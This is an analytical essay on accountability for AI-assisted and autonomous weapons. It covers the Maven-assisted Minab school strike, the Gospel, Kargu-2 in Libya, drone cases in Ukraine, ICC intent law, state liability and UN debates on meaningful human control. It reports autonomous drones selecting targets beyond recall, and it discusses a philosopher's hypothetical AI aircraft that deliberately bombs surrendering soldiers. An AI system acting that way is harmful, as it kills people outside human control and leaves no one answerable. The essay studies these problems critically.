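| Time for each decision | People needed for 1,000 decisions an hour |
|---|---|
| 3.6 seconds | 1 |
| 1 minute | about 17 |
| 72 seconds | 20 |
| 20 minutes | about 333 |

The row for 20 people matters because Probasco reports that the corps had a targeting cell of about that size and matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. If those 20 people made every decision themselves, each would have 72 seconds per decision, with no breaks and nobody checking anyone else's work. In that time a person could dismiss a tractor in a clear picture, but could hardly find out who lives in a house.

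Averages can also mislead, because many of the decisions would be easy. If junior staff dismissed 900 of the 1,000 candidates, a commander who had to approve the rest alone would have 36 seconds for each. If she delegated half of those, she would have 72 seconds for each of the rest. Judging whether anyone had time to decide would require knowing how long the approving officer spent on the targets that the army struck.

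### The Iran war and the school in Minab

In the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. That is about one every 86 seconds on average, and roughly ten times what had been possible before Maven. Officers may have spent longer than 86 seconds approving each target, since several could have worked at once and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before the war.

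The girls' school in Minab was among the places hit that day. By March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, an unnamed American official told Michigan Public (2026). Democrats in Congress asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it (Common Dreams). In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

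The most detailed account of AI's role comes from Bloomberg, which in September cited officials involved in the Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report that investigators found old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late October.

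In March, Albergotti's sources had blamed people, not AI. The two accounts can be reconciled. Air Force Times reports that the former officials pointed to out-of-date information that people had compiled and fed into Maven. If so, people failed to update the record, the software turned it into a recommendation, and others trusted the result. The same strike might have happened if a clerk, rather than the software, had read the record. But the software's speed may have removed a point at which an analyst would have looked for a newer picture.

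David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision. This is quite likely true, but it doesn't settle whether the approval was a human decision in more than form. If the approving officer saw only the record that Maven had used, the officer had no information that could reveal the mistake. The Pentagon could help settle this by disclosing what that officer saw, how long the review took, and how many other recommendations officers refused that day.

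Knowing that AI assisted a strike does not establish that AI caused a death. *The Independent* and the monitoring group Airwars identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi as the first civilian known to have been killed in an American airstrike that the military has acknowledged was assisted by AI (Newswav's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war*). "Assisted" could mean that software found the target, or only that it sorted the images an analyst used.

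### What happens to the time saved

Supporters of these systems argue that good tools give people more time to judge. Probasco describes how, without Maven, staff collect data, seek permission and match weapons to targets manually, with many opportunities for error. In Israel, a former officer told the *Post* that image recognition could do a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst who no longer has to search thousands of satellite pictures can spend longer on the few that matter.

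The argument is sound within limits. Suppose an analyst spends 50 minutes gathering information about each target and 10 minutes judging it. If software cuts the gathering to 5 minutes, she could spend 55 minutes judging one target an hour, or handle four targets an hour and still judge each for 10 minutes. At 12 targets an hour, she would have no time left for judgement. With the same software, the time she has to judge each target depends on how many targets her superiors demand.

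The number of targets has risen sharply where armies have used such tools in war. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of Israel's army, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel produced 100 a day, about 700 times as many. An army could still check each target as carefully if it added enough staff or if checking had become that much faster, but the *Post*'s sources say that Israel's army also relaxed its checks in Gaza. Yossi Sariel, who led the Israeli intelligence unit that built the Gospel, had written before the war that AI could "blast open" the "human bottleneck" in producing targets. That bottleneck included confirming each target with at least two independent sources and having a senior officer and a military lawyer review it.

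## Who decided, and who answers, when nobody approves the strike

An inquiry into the Minab strike could question the officer who approved it. In three other reported attacks, one in Libya and two in Ukraine, there may be nobody to question about the final choice of target, because the weapons were supposedly working without any link to their crews. The evidence varies widely from case to case, and in Libya it is doubtful that a machine chose a target.

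### Libya, 2020

In late March 2020, forces of Libya's internationally recognised government launched an offensive against those of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later, a UN panel of experts reported that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had attacked Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes on its target. The panel said these weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link. Several news outlets reported that robots may have hunted people by themselves for the first time.

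The panel had not quite written that. It did not state which weapons caused the casualties, or whether any Kargu-2 flew without a link to its operator. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the ICRC's website, reprints the passage with an article in which experts disagree about it. The drone analyst Zak Kallenborn thought the passage "heavily implies" that machine learning picked the targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London answered that the Kargu-2 could work that way, but that outsiders did not know whether it had, and that missiles and howitzers were hitting the same troops. STM, the manufacturer, had advertised algorithms that work against vehicles and people. After the UN report, it denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

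Even someone watching the attack might not have been able to tell whether a pilot was controlling the Kargu-2s. Kallenborn points out that a Kargu-2 operating autonomously looks exactly the same, because the difference is in the programming. People sent weapons after a retreating army, but what the Kargu-2s decided, if anything, is unknown.

### Bakhmut, 2024

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, described the Ukrainian test to *New Scientist* at a press event in London, and SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) summarises his account. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode". From then on nobody could see their video. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found the remains of "a couple of soldiers, one truck". No camera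 recorded the strikes, so investigators inferred from the remains that the ten drones were responsible.

The Ukrainian government has not confirmed any of this. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes confirmation as unlikely, because Ukraine officially has no such weapons in service and its rules require a person to verify the target before the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy's story should be treated with caution, since he sells drones and said he would love to work without that restriction. But he also said it was a single test that nobody repeated, and his own country's rules forbid what he described, so he is less likely to have invented it to please customers.

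If he is right, people chose the area, the number of drones and when they would start searching for targets, and the drones selected which soldiers to strike. Because every person and vehicle in the area was a target, the software may only have had to distinguish people and trucks from trees.

The dead were apparently Russian soldiers, whom Ukrainian troops may lawfully attack, so there may be no wrongful killing for anyone to answer for. That would change if one of them had been lying wounded or trying to surrender. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that using a drone while knowing it cannot spare such people may amount to an order to leave no survivors, which the law forbids. The use Kokhanovskyy describes comes uncomfortably close to that.

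### Zaporizhzhia, 2026

The Russian attack of 6 July 2026 left much better evidence. The fullest account is an investigation by *The New York Times*, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises. About six drones flew in a group towards the city. They had cameras but no antennas and were not transmitting. The operators had programmed them to fly to a particular target, such as a petrol station. Each drone was then to pick something nearby to hit from the kinds of object it had learned to recognise, such as propane tanks. One drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii, whose names appear in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

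Ukrainian officials and drone experts worked this out from wreckage, so nearly all the evidence comes from one side in the war. The onboard computer was not encrypted, and they could read the terrain images it steered by and the code that listed what it should attack. The reporters saw the remains of two other drones, but their article does not show the one that killed the three. Still, code from a captured computer is harder to dispute than a drone maker's recollections.

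These three deaths were less than 1% of that month's civilian toll. JURIST's *UN humanitarian chief warns increased drone use against civilians* (2026) gives a UN estimate of 437 civilians killed in Ukraine in July.

### Who decided in Zaporizhzhia

The people who planned and launched the attack made the decision, in the moral sense. They chose to strike a petrol station in a city, to use a weapon they could not call back, and to have it look for tanks of flammable gas. A court could ask them for their reasons for each choice.

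It is less clear what the drone decided in the functional sense. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators selected a category of target and not a victim. But according to Meduza and The Insider, they had also selected the station. A station has only a few propane tanks, so a drone sent there has far fewer targets to choose from than one searching a whole city. Lawyers could even dispute whether such a drone fits the UN experts' characterisation of an autonomous weapon, since the tanks at one station might count as a "specific group" that people had chosen.

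In any case, the drone never hit a tank. Gizmodo reports that it crashed into a wall first. The three people died because of a steering mistake, and the drone would have exploded at the same spot if the pavement had been empty. So it determined who died only in the way a change of wind determined which trench the gas reached in the First World War. It may have decided to go for a tank, but it is misleading to say it decided to kill Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii. If Kokhanovskyy's story is true, "the machine decided whom to kill" describes the test near Bakhmut far better, although there is better evidence for the Zaporizhzhia strike and its victims were innocent.

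A pilot might have hit the same wall, or seen people running and turned away, or aimed at them. In 2025, a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone pilots in Kherson province had deliberately hunted civilians, and called the killings crimes against humanity. After visiting the area in August, the UN's humanitarian chief, Tom Fletcher, warned that accountability for piloted drone strikes diminishes as pilots move farther from their victims, JURIST reports.

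### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article. He started from the common view that we can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets this condition because they wrote the rules it follows. A machine that learns can change its own rules after it leaves the factory, and then neither the maker nor the user knows what those rules are. Matthias's examples were mainly civilian, such as a lift controller that learns from the traffic in its building. He concluded that people must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm the machines do.

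The argument applies only partly to most current drones, because manufacturers who freeze the software before delivery can test the exact version that will fly.

Sparrow applied the problem to war three years later. He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned the army that the machine might choose the wrong targets. He thought it also unfair to blame the officer who sent it, because the more the machine acts for reasons of its own, the less its actions are his. He saw no point in blaming the machine, since nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. He compared the machine to a child soldier, who can choose to kill but is not fully answerable for it.

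Robillard's dilemma addresses this kind of machine, which is quite unlike the drones in Ukraine. A drone that flies into a wall had no reasons for doing so, and Sparrow himself treats merely unpredictable weapons as he treats long-range artillery. The responsibility gap he describes therefore hardly arises in Zaporizhzhia.

A legal gap could still exist. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur, listed the people who might be held responsible: programmers, those who build or sell the hardware, commanders, the subordinates who deploy the weapon, and political leaders. If none of them could properly be held responsible, he wrote, there would be a "responsibility vacuum", and the weapon should count as unlawful for that reason alone.

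### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The International Criminal Court could try the operators of the Zaporizhzhia drone if it could arrest them. Ukraine joined the court in January 2025, and the court has jurisdiction over war crimes committed in Ukraine even though Russia is not a member.

The main obstacle is Article 30 of the court's statute, which allows a conviction only if the accused acted with intent and knowledge, unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends conduct if he means to engage in it, and intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The intent and knowledge required of the operators depend on the charge.

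| War crime | What the accused must have meant or known | The operators in Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|
| Directing an attack against civilians | He meant to attack people he knew were civilians | Hard to prove, because they seem to have aimed at tanks |
| Directing an attack against a civilian object | He meant to attack an object he knew was civilian | The most promising charge, unless they believed the station supplied the army |
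| Launching an attack that would do clearly excessive harm to civilians | He knew that it would do such harm | Uncertain, because it depends on what they expected exploding propane to do in a city |

The second charge does not require that anyone meant to kill the three people or that a person chose the tank. The crime is directing the attack, so the operators could be convicted even though the drone missed. Petrol stations are normally civilian objects, though one that fuels army vehicles may be a lawful target. In 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity grid, and the charges include attacks on civilian objects. Prosecutors did not have to show that any of the four had a particular victim in mind.

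Intent is a more serious obstacle when the target is plainly lawful and the weapon goes astray, as could happen with the five drones that search for armoured vehicles. The commander knows there is about a 23 per cent chance that at least one of them will hit the wrong thing. The court's appeals judges held in 2014 that a person must foresee a consequence as virtually certain, and 23 per cent is far below that. She therefore does not intend the death of the man in the armoured tractor, either in the ordinary sense or under Article 30.

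In a way, her superiors know more than she does. A general who approves a hundred such missions should expect about 25 wrong hits, and can be practically certain of some. But this knowledge would not help a prosecutor much, because any general who runs a long artillery campaign is equally certain that it will kill civilians, and that alone is not a crime.

Recklessness is a lower standard. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it without a good enough reason. In the 2003 trial of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who besieged Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that attacking civilians recklessly counts as attacking them wilfully, but that negligence is not enough. Under that rule, a commander who had heard about the farmers' armoured tractors and launched anyway might be guilty, but one who had carelessly never thought about tractors would not be.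 At the International Criminal Court, even the first commander would probably be acquitted, because its judges have generally held that Article 30 excludes recklessness.

### Drones that nobody can observe

Castellanos-Jankiewicz, writing in November 2026, thinks the whole approach fails for drones cut off by jamming. Once the link is gone, people can be held responsible only on the basis of what they entered before launch. At that point the software can recognize a category of target, but nobody has identified the specific object it will hit, so nobody has formed an intention about that object. Since the law ties guilt to intent about a specific attack, he expects a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably while nobody is observing it will probably never face prosecution. He adds that nobody can check afterwards what the drone detected. He thinks swarms make the problem worse, because the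 law treats each attack as the result of one decision, and in a swarm many machines contribute to it.

He conflates a point about guilt with a point about proof. A good reply on guilt is that the wrongful decision may be the launch. A commander knows before she sends the drones that she will not be able to watch them. If she knows that they can't tell an ambulance from a troop carrier and sends them into a town anyway, she acts with ordinary human intention. For this reason, Nasu holds that autonomous weapons create no accountability gap. Commanders answer for every weapon they use and must confine it to conditions in which its attacks will be lawful, and if they cannot, using it is already illegal.

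The Yugoslavia tribunal decided a similar case that didn't involve AI. In May 1995 Milan Martić, the leader of Croatia's breakaway Serbs, ordered his forces to fire cluster rockets at Zagreb. The rockets killed seven people and wounded more than 200. The defence argued that there were military targets in the city. The judges thought this made no difference, because the rockets were too inaccurate at that range to hit a particular target, and Martić knew what they would do in a crowded city. They convicted him of attacking civilians, though he did not know which civilians the rockets would hit.

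So a person can be guilty of a death that he left to chance. But the case against Martić depended on what he knew. Suppose a commander's drones have passed good tests and then fail in a way that nobody suspected. Under the reply, nobody is guilty, and perhaps nobody should be, since the death may be a real accident. The harder case is the commander whose army never tested the drones near a town. Martić knew that his rockets were inaccurate, whereas she doesn't know how her drones will behave, and under Article 30 her ignorance helps her. Officers are therefore safer from conviction if their army doesn't test carefully, because careful testing produces documents that could convict them, and without it they can say that they had no idea. This seems to me the best reason to agree with Castellanos-Jankiewicz that we need a law that does not rest on intent alone.

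The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia suggests that he is too pessimistic about proof. The captured computer held a list of what the drone was to attack, which is evidence of what people had chosen, although it may not show what was in the camera's view in the last seconds. Small Wars Journal warns that autonomous drones leave no operator logs or video, so armies can more easily deny what they did. That is a serious problem for investigating the strike itself, but it matters less if the wrong was launching the drone, because orders, test reports and target lists can survive even if the drone is destroyed. Investigators would still have to find out who loaded the list.

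### The commander's duty over subordinates

Under Article 28 of the court's statute, a commander with effective control of troops can also be guilty of their crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a far lower standard than virtual certainty, so command responsibility looks like a way around Article 30.

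In the part of his 2013 report that Rešlová reprints, Heyns considered treating the robot as the commander's subordinate. The analogy fails because a robot cannot commit a crime, so the commander has no crime to prevent or punish. Heyns also doubted that commanders would understand the programming well enough to deserve punishment for its results.

The rule does apply to the people who launch the drone. If the operators in Zaporizhzhia committed a crime by attacking the station, officers above them who should have known about it may share the guilt. But if the operators had no criminal intent, no subordinate committed a crime, and the lower "should have known" standard does not apply.

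According to Ukraine, Russia had been testing these drones on Zaporizhzhia since May, and accounts of how one of them missed have been public since August. After that, an officer who keeps sending the same model of drone to the same city cannot claim that nobody could have foreseen another miss.

### Programmers and companies

At least two kinds of programming went into the Zaporizhzhia drone. Somebody trained it to recognise propane tanks, and somebody, possibly the same person, wrote or adapted the software that steered it. Nobody has publicly identified either. The trainer may have had the guiltier state of mind, if he knew that the tanks would be at civilian petrol stations. But the steering apparently caused the three deaths, and whoever worked on it may have wanted only to make the drone fly straight. Under the court's statute, a programmer is guilty of assisting a crime only if he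 acted for the purpose of making it easier, which is difficult to show for someone who worked on navigation.

The court tries only individuals, so it could try a company's managers but not the company itself. National courts have convicted suppliers. A Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq a chemical that Saddam Hussein's government turned into mustard gas. The chemical also has innocent uses, but the judges found that he knew what Iraq wanted it for.

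The American chip maker Nvidia is much further from the crime. Its Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots that costs a few hundred dollars, turned up in the Russian drones. According to The Insider, Nvidia told *The New York Times* that it does not sell the device in Russia, that resellers do, and that it cannot track each unit. In August Ukrainian military intelligence found the same model in a Russian cruise missile, with markings showing that it was made after the West had restricted such exports. Nvidia almost certainly knows by now that some of its computers end up in weapons, but that does not mean it knows which buyer will put one in a drone. Governments could make sellers check their customers more carefully without proving that anyone at Nvidia was complicit in a killing.

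Firms that make weapons know what they are for, but in the United States a 1988 Supreme Court decision often protects them from claims for compensation. The father of a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter had sued its manufacturer over the design of the escape hatch. The court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design fault if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that only the supplier knew about. This gives companies a reason to disclose faults, but it helps less with a learned image model, because the company may not know the model's worst faults either. It could then warn of every danger it knew about and still not have to compensate the victims.

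Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants companies to be liable, and complains that the UN experts' report gives them no responsibility. Some firms may also operate weapons as well as supply them. Kokhanovskyy said "we just launch it" when he described the test near Bakhmut. If "we" meant his own staff, Aero Center was an operator that day, and its employees would be answerable in the same way as a crew in uniform.

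### The state

Since 1907, treaties have made a state responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do in war. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), an opinion column about the Zaporizhzhia strike, is therefore wrong about states when it says that no rules govern accountability in such cases. Under the general law of state responsibility, a claimant has to show that the conduct was the state's and broke an international obligation. It usually does not matter whether any individual had a guilty mind. If Russian troops launched the drone, the attack counts as Russia's conduct, whatever part of it the software decided.

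Heyns suggested putting more weight on state responsibility for this reason, except in the case of armed groups, which have no state to answer for them.

The law is much weaker at making states pay. The International Court of Justice can hear a claim only if both governments have accepted its jurisdiction, and a state at war is unlikely to compensate its enemy's citizens willingly. The United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of the Iranian victims in 1996, eight years after the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, and never admitted legal liability. Relatives of people killed in Ukraine can file claims with a register that the Council of Europe set up in 2023 only to record them.

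Compensation also differs from punishment in that taxpayers bear the cost, and the officer who chose the petrol station may never hear about it. It is a poor substitute for victims' families who want somebody to explain himself in court. It may still influence armies, because a ministry that has to pay for every wrong strike has a reason to test its drones properly, even if no officer risks prison.

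State responsibility also has a gap, because a claimant must prove that the state broke the law. If the army had good reason to think the target lawful and took all feasible precautions, a strike caused by an unforeseen fault in the drone may break no rule, and the state then owes nothing. In her 2016 article *War Torts*, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed that states pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no individual is guilty of a crime. Governments could go further and drop the requirement to prove a violation.

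Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage it does on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed compensation, relying partly on that treaty, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million Canadian dollars. Under a similar rule for autonomous weapons, the families of Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii would have to prove only that the drone was Russian and that it killed their relatives. Armies would resist such a rule because it would make cheap drones more expensive to use near civilians.

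## What meaningful human control requires

Compensation rules apply only after someone has died. Campaigners have long wanted a standard that people must meet before they launch a weapon, and since 2013 many have called it "meaningful human control". The phrase is hard to object to, but it is unclear what a commander must know and be able to do for her control to count as meaningful.

### Where the phrase comes from

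Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013, in a paper about British policy. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control, and the group wanted ministers to explain what that meant. The group called for meaningful human control over each attack. In a follow-up paper that November, it said that operators need enough information about the target area and the weapon's effects, a person must start the attack by a positive act, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

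In 2016 Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the political scientist Heather Roff set out two premises behind the phrase "meaningful human control". The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon. The captain who would approve a strike whatever picture the drone sent him therefore lacks meaningful control, although he is in the loop. Moyes thought "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" might also work in place of "meaningful". He wanted governments to say how much control they considered enough.

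### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which it matters what a person would have done if the reasons had been different. A shoplifter who steals a watch but would have put it back on noticing a guard responds to reasons, while a kleptomaniac who would have taken it anyway does not, even if the two thefts look identical.

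Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask the same question about a whole system of people, machines and procedures. They propose two conditions for meaningful human control:

- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software separate a person from the effects.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person to account for its effects.

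Neither condition requires anyone to watch or steer the machine. We can apply tracking to the five drones by imagining different circumstances and asking whether the drones would respond as they should.

| What is different | Should a drone strike? | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is a grain lorry | No | Nearly always pass over it |
| The vehicle is an armoured ambulance with a red cross | No | Probably strike, unless its training covered the emblem |
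| The tank's crew is surrendering | No | Strike |
| The commander's engineers have blown up the bridge | Perhaps not | Strike, because nobody can tell it |
| The tank has mud on its turret | Yes | Possibly pass over it |

The drones track one of the commander's reasons fairly well but barely track most of the others. In the muddy tank case, a drone fails differently, by responding to something that is not a reason.

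But the condition applies to the whole system, which includes the commander. If she asks the engineers about their plans before the flight, keeps the drones to a desert track and limits the flight to ten minutes, the system responds to reasons that the drones cannot detect. A strength of the theory is that it explains why the same weapon may be acceptable in one place and not in another, without any claim about the machine's mind.

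However, the theory does not specify which possible situations count. We can never rule out that an ambulance will take the desert track. No weapon, not even a rifle, would pass if it had to respond correctly in every situation we can imagine. If the test covers only likely situations, someone must decide how likely a situation has to be to count.

It is also unclear whose reasons a weapon must respond to. If an officer wants a village destroyed and his drones destroy it, they respond perfectly to his wishes. Requiring the reasons to be moral excludes his, but two armies that disagree about how many civilian deaths are acceptable may then disagree about whether the same weapon is under control.

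The usual example of tracing is a drunk driver. When he hits a cyclist, he may be too drunk to control the car, but we trace the accident back to his earlier decision to drink when he knew he would be driving. Similarly, nobody controls a drone as it dives, so we have to look for someone who understood beforehand what it might do.

Tracing requires at least one person who is in a position to understand both the weapon and its likely effects. When a drone hits the armoured tractor, there may be no such person. Perhaps the engineer who trained the image model knew that it performed poorly on home-made armour but had never heard of the farming district, while the commander knew about the tractors but not the model's weakness. Between them they would then have known enough to foresee the mistake, but neither would have met the requirement.

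The army could meet this condition by testing the drones over farmland and telling the commander the results. She would not have to understand the model's millions of numbers. Stop Killer Robots (2026) says users need "functional understanding", which it calls a key component of meaningful human control. The commander would also have to understand her own role. If she believes she has delegated the choice of targets and that the drones are responsible for it, she fails the tracing condition however well she knows the machine.

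### Why the UN experts changed the words

Russia and the United States resisted the language of control early on. Both objected to references to human control in the experts' 2019 outcome document, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in its directive. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that the United States has rejected fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations.

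By late 2024 the chair's draft used a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which kept the word "control" but let the amount vary with the circumstances. Even Article 36, the group that coined the phrase "meaningful human control", could accept a text of this kind. Its *No reason to delay negotiations* (2024) calls an earlier draft a good summary of the key obligations needed to preserve such control.

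Campaigners still had reason to prefer "meaningful" to "appropriate" as the standard for human control. "Meaningful" implies that some amounts of control are too small to count, whereas a government can argue that very little control is appropriate in its own context. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event during the final week of the experts' meetings whose title referred to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The phrase "meaningful human control" remains in use, for instance in the full title of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from 18 November.

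During that last week, the chair proposed another change, from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". The United Nations transcript shows that delegates disagreed sharply about it. Israel welcomed the change because the old order could suggest that a person must control the system continuously. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. Norway called even the old wording a major concession. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to attach "human" to both nouns.

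The new order prevailed. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said before the group adopted its report that it understood "control and human judgment" to create no new legal standard and not to require constant direct control.

The dispute about wording reflected a disagreement about when people must be able to act on their judgement. The chair proposed that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined, from the anticipated effects of the attack, that using the weapon would be lawful. Ireland wanted people also to remain able to act on their judgement while the system operates. Singapore replied that this seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive in seconds. Norway answered that nobody was asking for constant control, but that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people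 must be able to apply it to the system at that point.

The commander of the five drones would satisfy the chair's wording if she determined before launch that the strikes would be lawful. Under Ireland's and Norway's wording, she would have a problem when her engineers blew up the bridge after 20 minutes, because she could form a new judgement but could not act on it. As Pakistan explained, care is a standard of conduct, while capacity is an ability to act, so a commander can be diligent and still unable to stop her weapon.

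The ICRC's delegate took something of a middle position, arguing that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. On this view, a very short flight might sometimes make a radio link unnecessary.

### The measures in the experts' text

The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) is more concrete about measures than about principles. It lists five measures, several of which were changed or contested in 2026.

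| Measure in the December draft | What happened in 2026 | The five drones |
|---|---|---|
| A person assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command and with due regard for ethics | The final report omits the reference to ethical considerations | The commander must judge the likely effects before launch |
| Those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including through limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | The chair's revision in the last week left out the number of engagements | Armoured vehicles, 40 minutes, 4 square kilometres, five strikes |
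| The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a person, including by learning during the mission | Israel wanted to rule out only changes that would violate the law | They pass if the makers froze the model |
| People can deactivate the system in time, "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself | The July draft kept a measure of this kind | Nobody can recall them, but a timer could destroy them |
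| The system stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects | The July draft no longer had the restriction on targets | They pass, unless they misidentify a vehicle |

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the experts' 2023 report already included limits on target types, duration and scope similar to those in the second row.

The drones could pass most of these tests and still hit an ambulance. The words "and/or" allow a weapon that nobody can recall, as long as it eventually destroys itself. A timer set for 40 minutes wouldn't protect a crew that surrenders after ten. The legal assessment is the most demanding measure, because the commander can't make it properly without knowing how the drones behave around ambulances.

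Governments also disagreed about whether states would have to take all these measures. Israel called them practical tools for specific circumstances, and Canada did not consider them cumulative obligations. The ICRC and Bangladesh wanted them to be firm requirements. The ICRC pointed out that the measures already leave the details open, since they set no maximum area or flight time. Norway called the chair's proposed introductory sentence "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional.

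The draft of 3 September was more flexible still, asking people to consider the relevant factors "as feasible". Sri Lanka objected that an army in intense fighting could use this wording to excuse unmonitored weapons by saying that monitoring was not feasible. Stop Killer Robots feared that governments would treat the measures as an "optional menu", according to the United Nations transcript.

The July draft had also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The draft of 3 September dropped explainability, and Human Rights Watch reports that the final report, as adopted, mentions none of the four. In January, Human Rights Watch had called these characteristics essential to making human control meaningful in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026).

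Understanding still has some role in the report. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair explained that the risk measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. But the deletions make the tracing condition harder to meet. A commander can foresee what a weapon will do only if its behaviour is predictable, and without a usable record, an investigator may be unable to work out why it failed.

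The manufacturer often knows the most about how a weapon fails. Yet Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026) find in *Human Responsibility and Accountability* that the experts' framework places few direct obligations on companies that develop autonomous capabilities. A government can write such duties into its contracts, but the commander depends on the government having done so.

### What the limits do to the number of mistakes

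An invented calculation shows how limits on time, area and number of strikes work together. Suppose the drones can make at most K strikes. During the flight they meet n vehicles that are not lawful targets, and they mistake each for an armoured vehicle with probability f, the false-alarm rate. On average there will be n × f false alarms. If every wrongful strike comes from a false alarm, and each false alarm leads to at most one strike, then:

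expected wrongful strikes ≤ the smaller of K and n × f.

Say that 20 civilian vehicles are in the square at launch and 30 more arrive each hour. Another 20 arrive in 40 minutes, so n is 40. If f is 2 per cent, the drones will raise 0.8 false alarms on average.

| Flight time | Strikes allowed (K) | Civilian vehicles met (n) | n × f | Upper bound on expected wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
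| 40 minutes | 5 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 hours | 5 | 140 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 hours | 1 | 140 | 2.8 | 1 |

In the 40-minute flight, most of the reduction in the bound comes from the time limit, and the cap of five strikes adds little. In the four-hour flight, a cap of one strike lowers the bound from 2.8 to 1. Halving the area would also help, since it would roughly halve the number of civilian vehicles the drones meet.

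The false-alarm rate f is the share of civilian vehicles the drones meet that they wrongly match, whereas the earlier figure of nineteen in twenty is the share of their matches that are correct. If the drones recognise twelve tanks in the square and raise 0.8 false alarms on average, about one match in 16 will be wrong. If the tanks have left, every match will be wrong, even though the image model is no worse. A commander who knows only that the drones are "95 per cent accurate" cannot foresee this. The bound holds however many tanks there are.

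A low limit on the number of wrongful strikes can still leave a high risk that one occurs. If there are no tanks and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent, in the 40-minute flight. In four hours it rises to about 94 per cent. Capping the longer flight at one strike therefore rules out a second wrongful strike, but the first is still very likely.

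The calculation also depends on assumptions that could easily fail:

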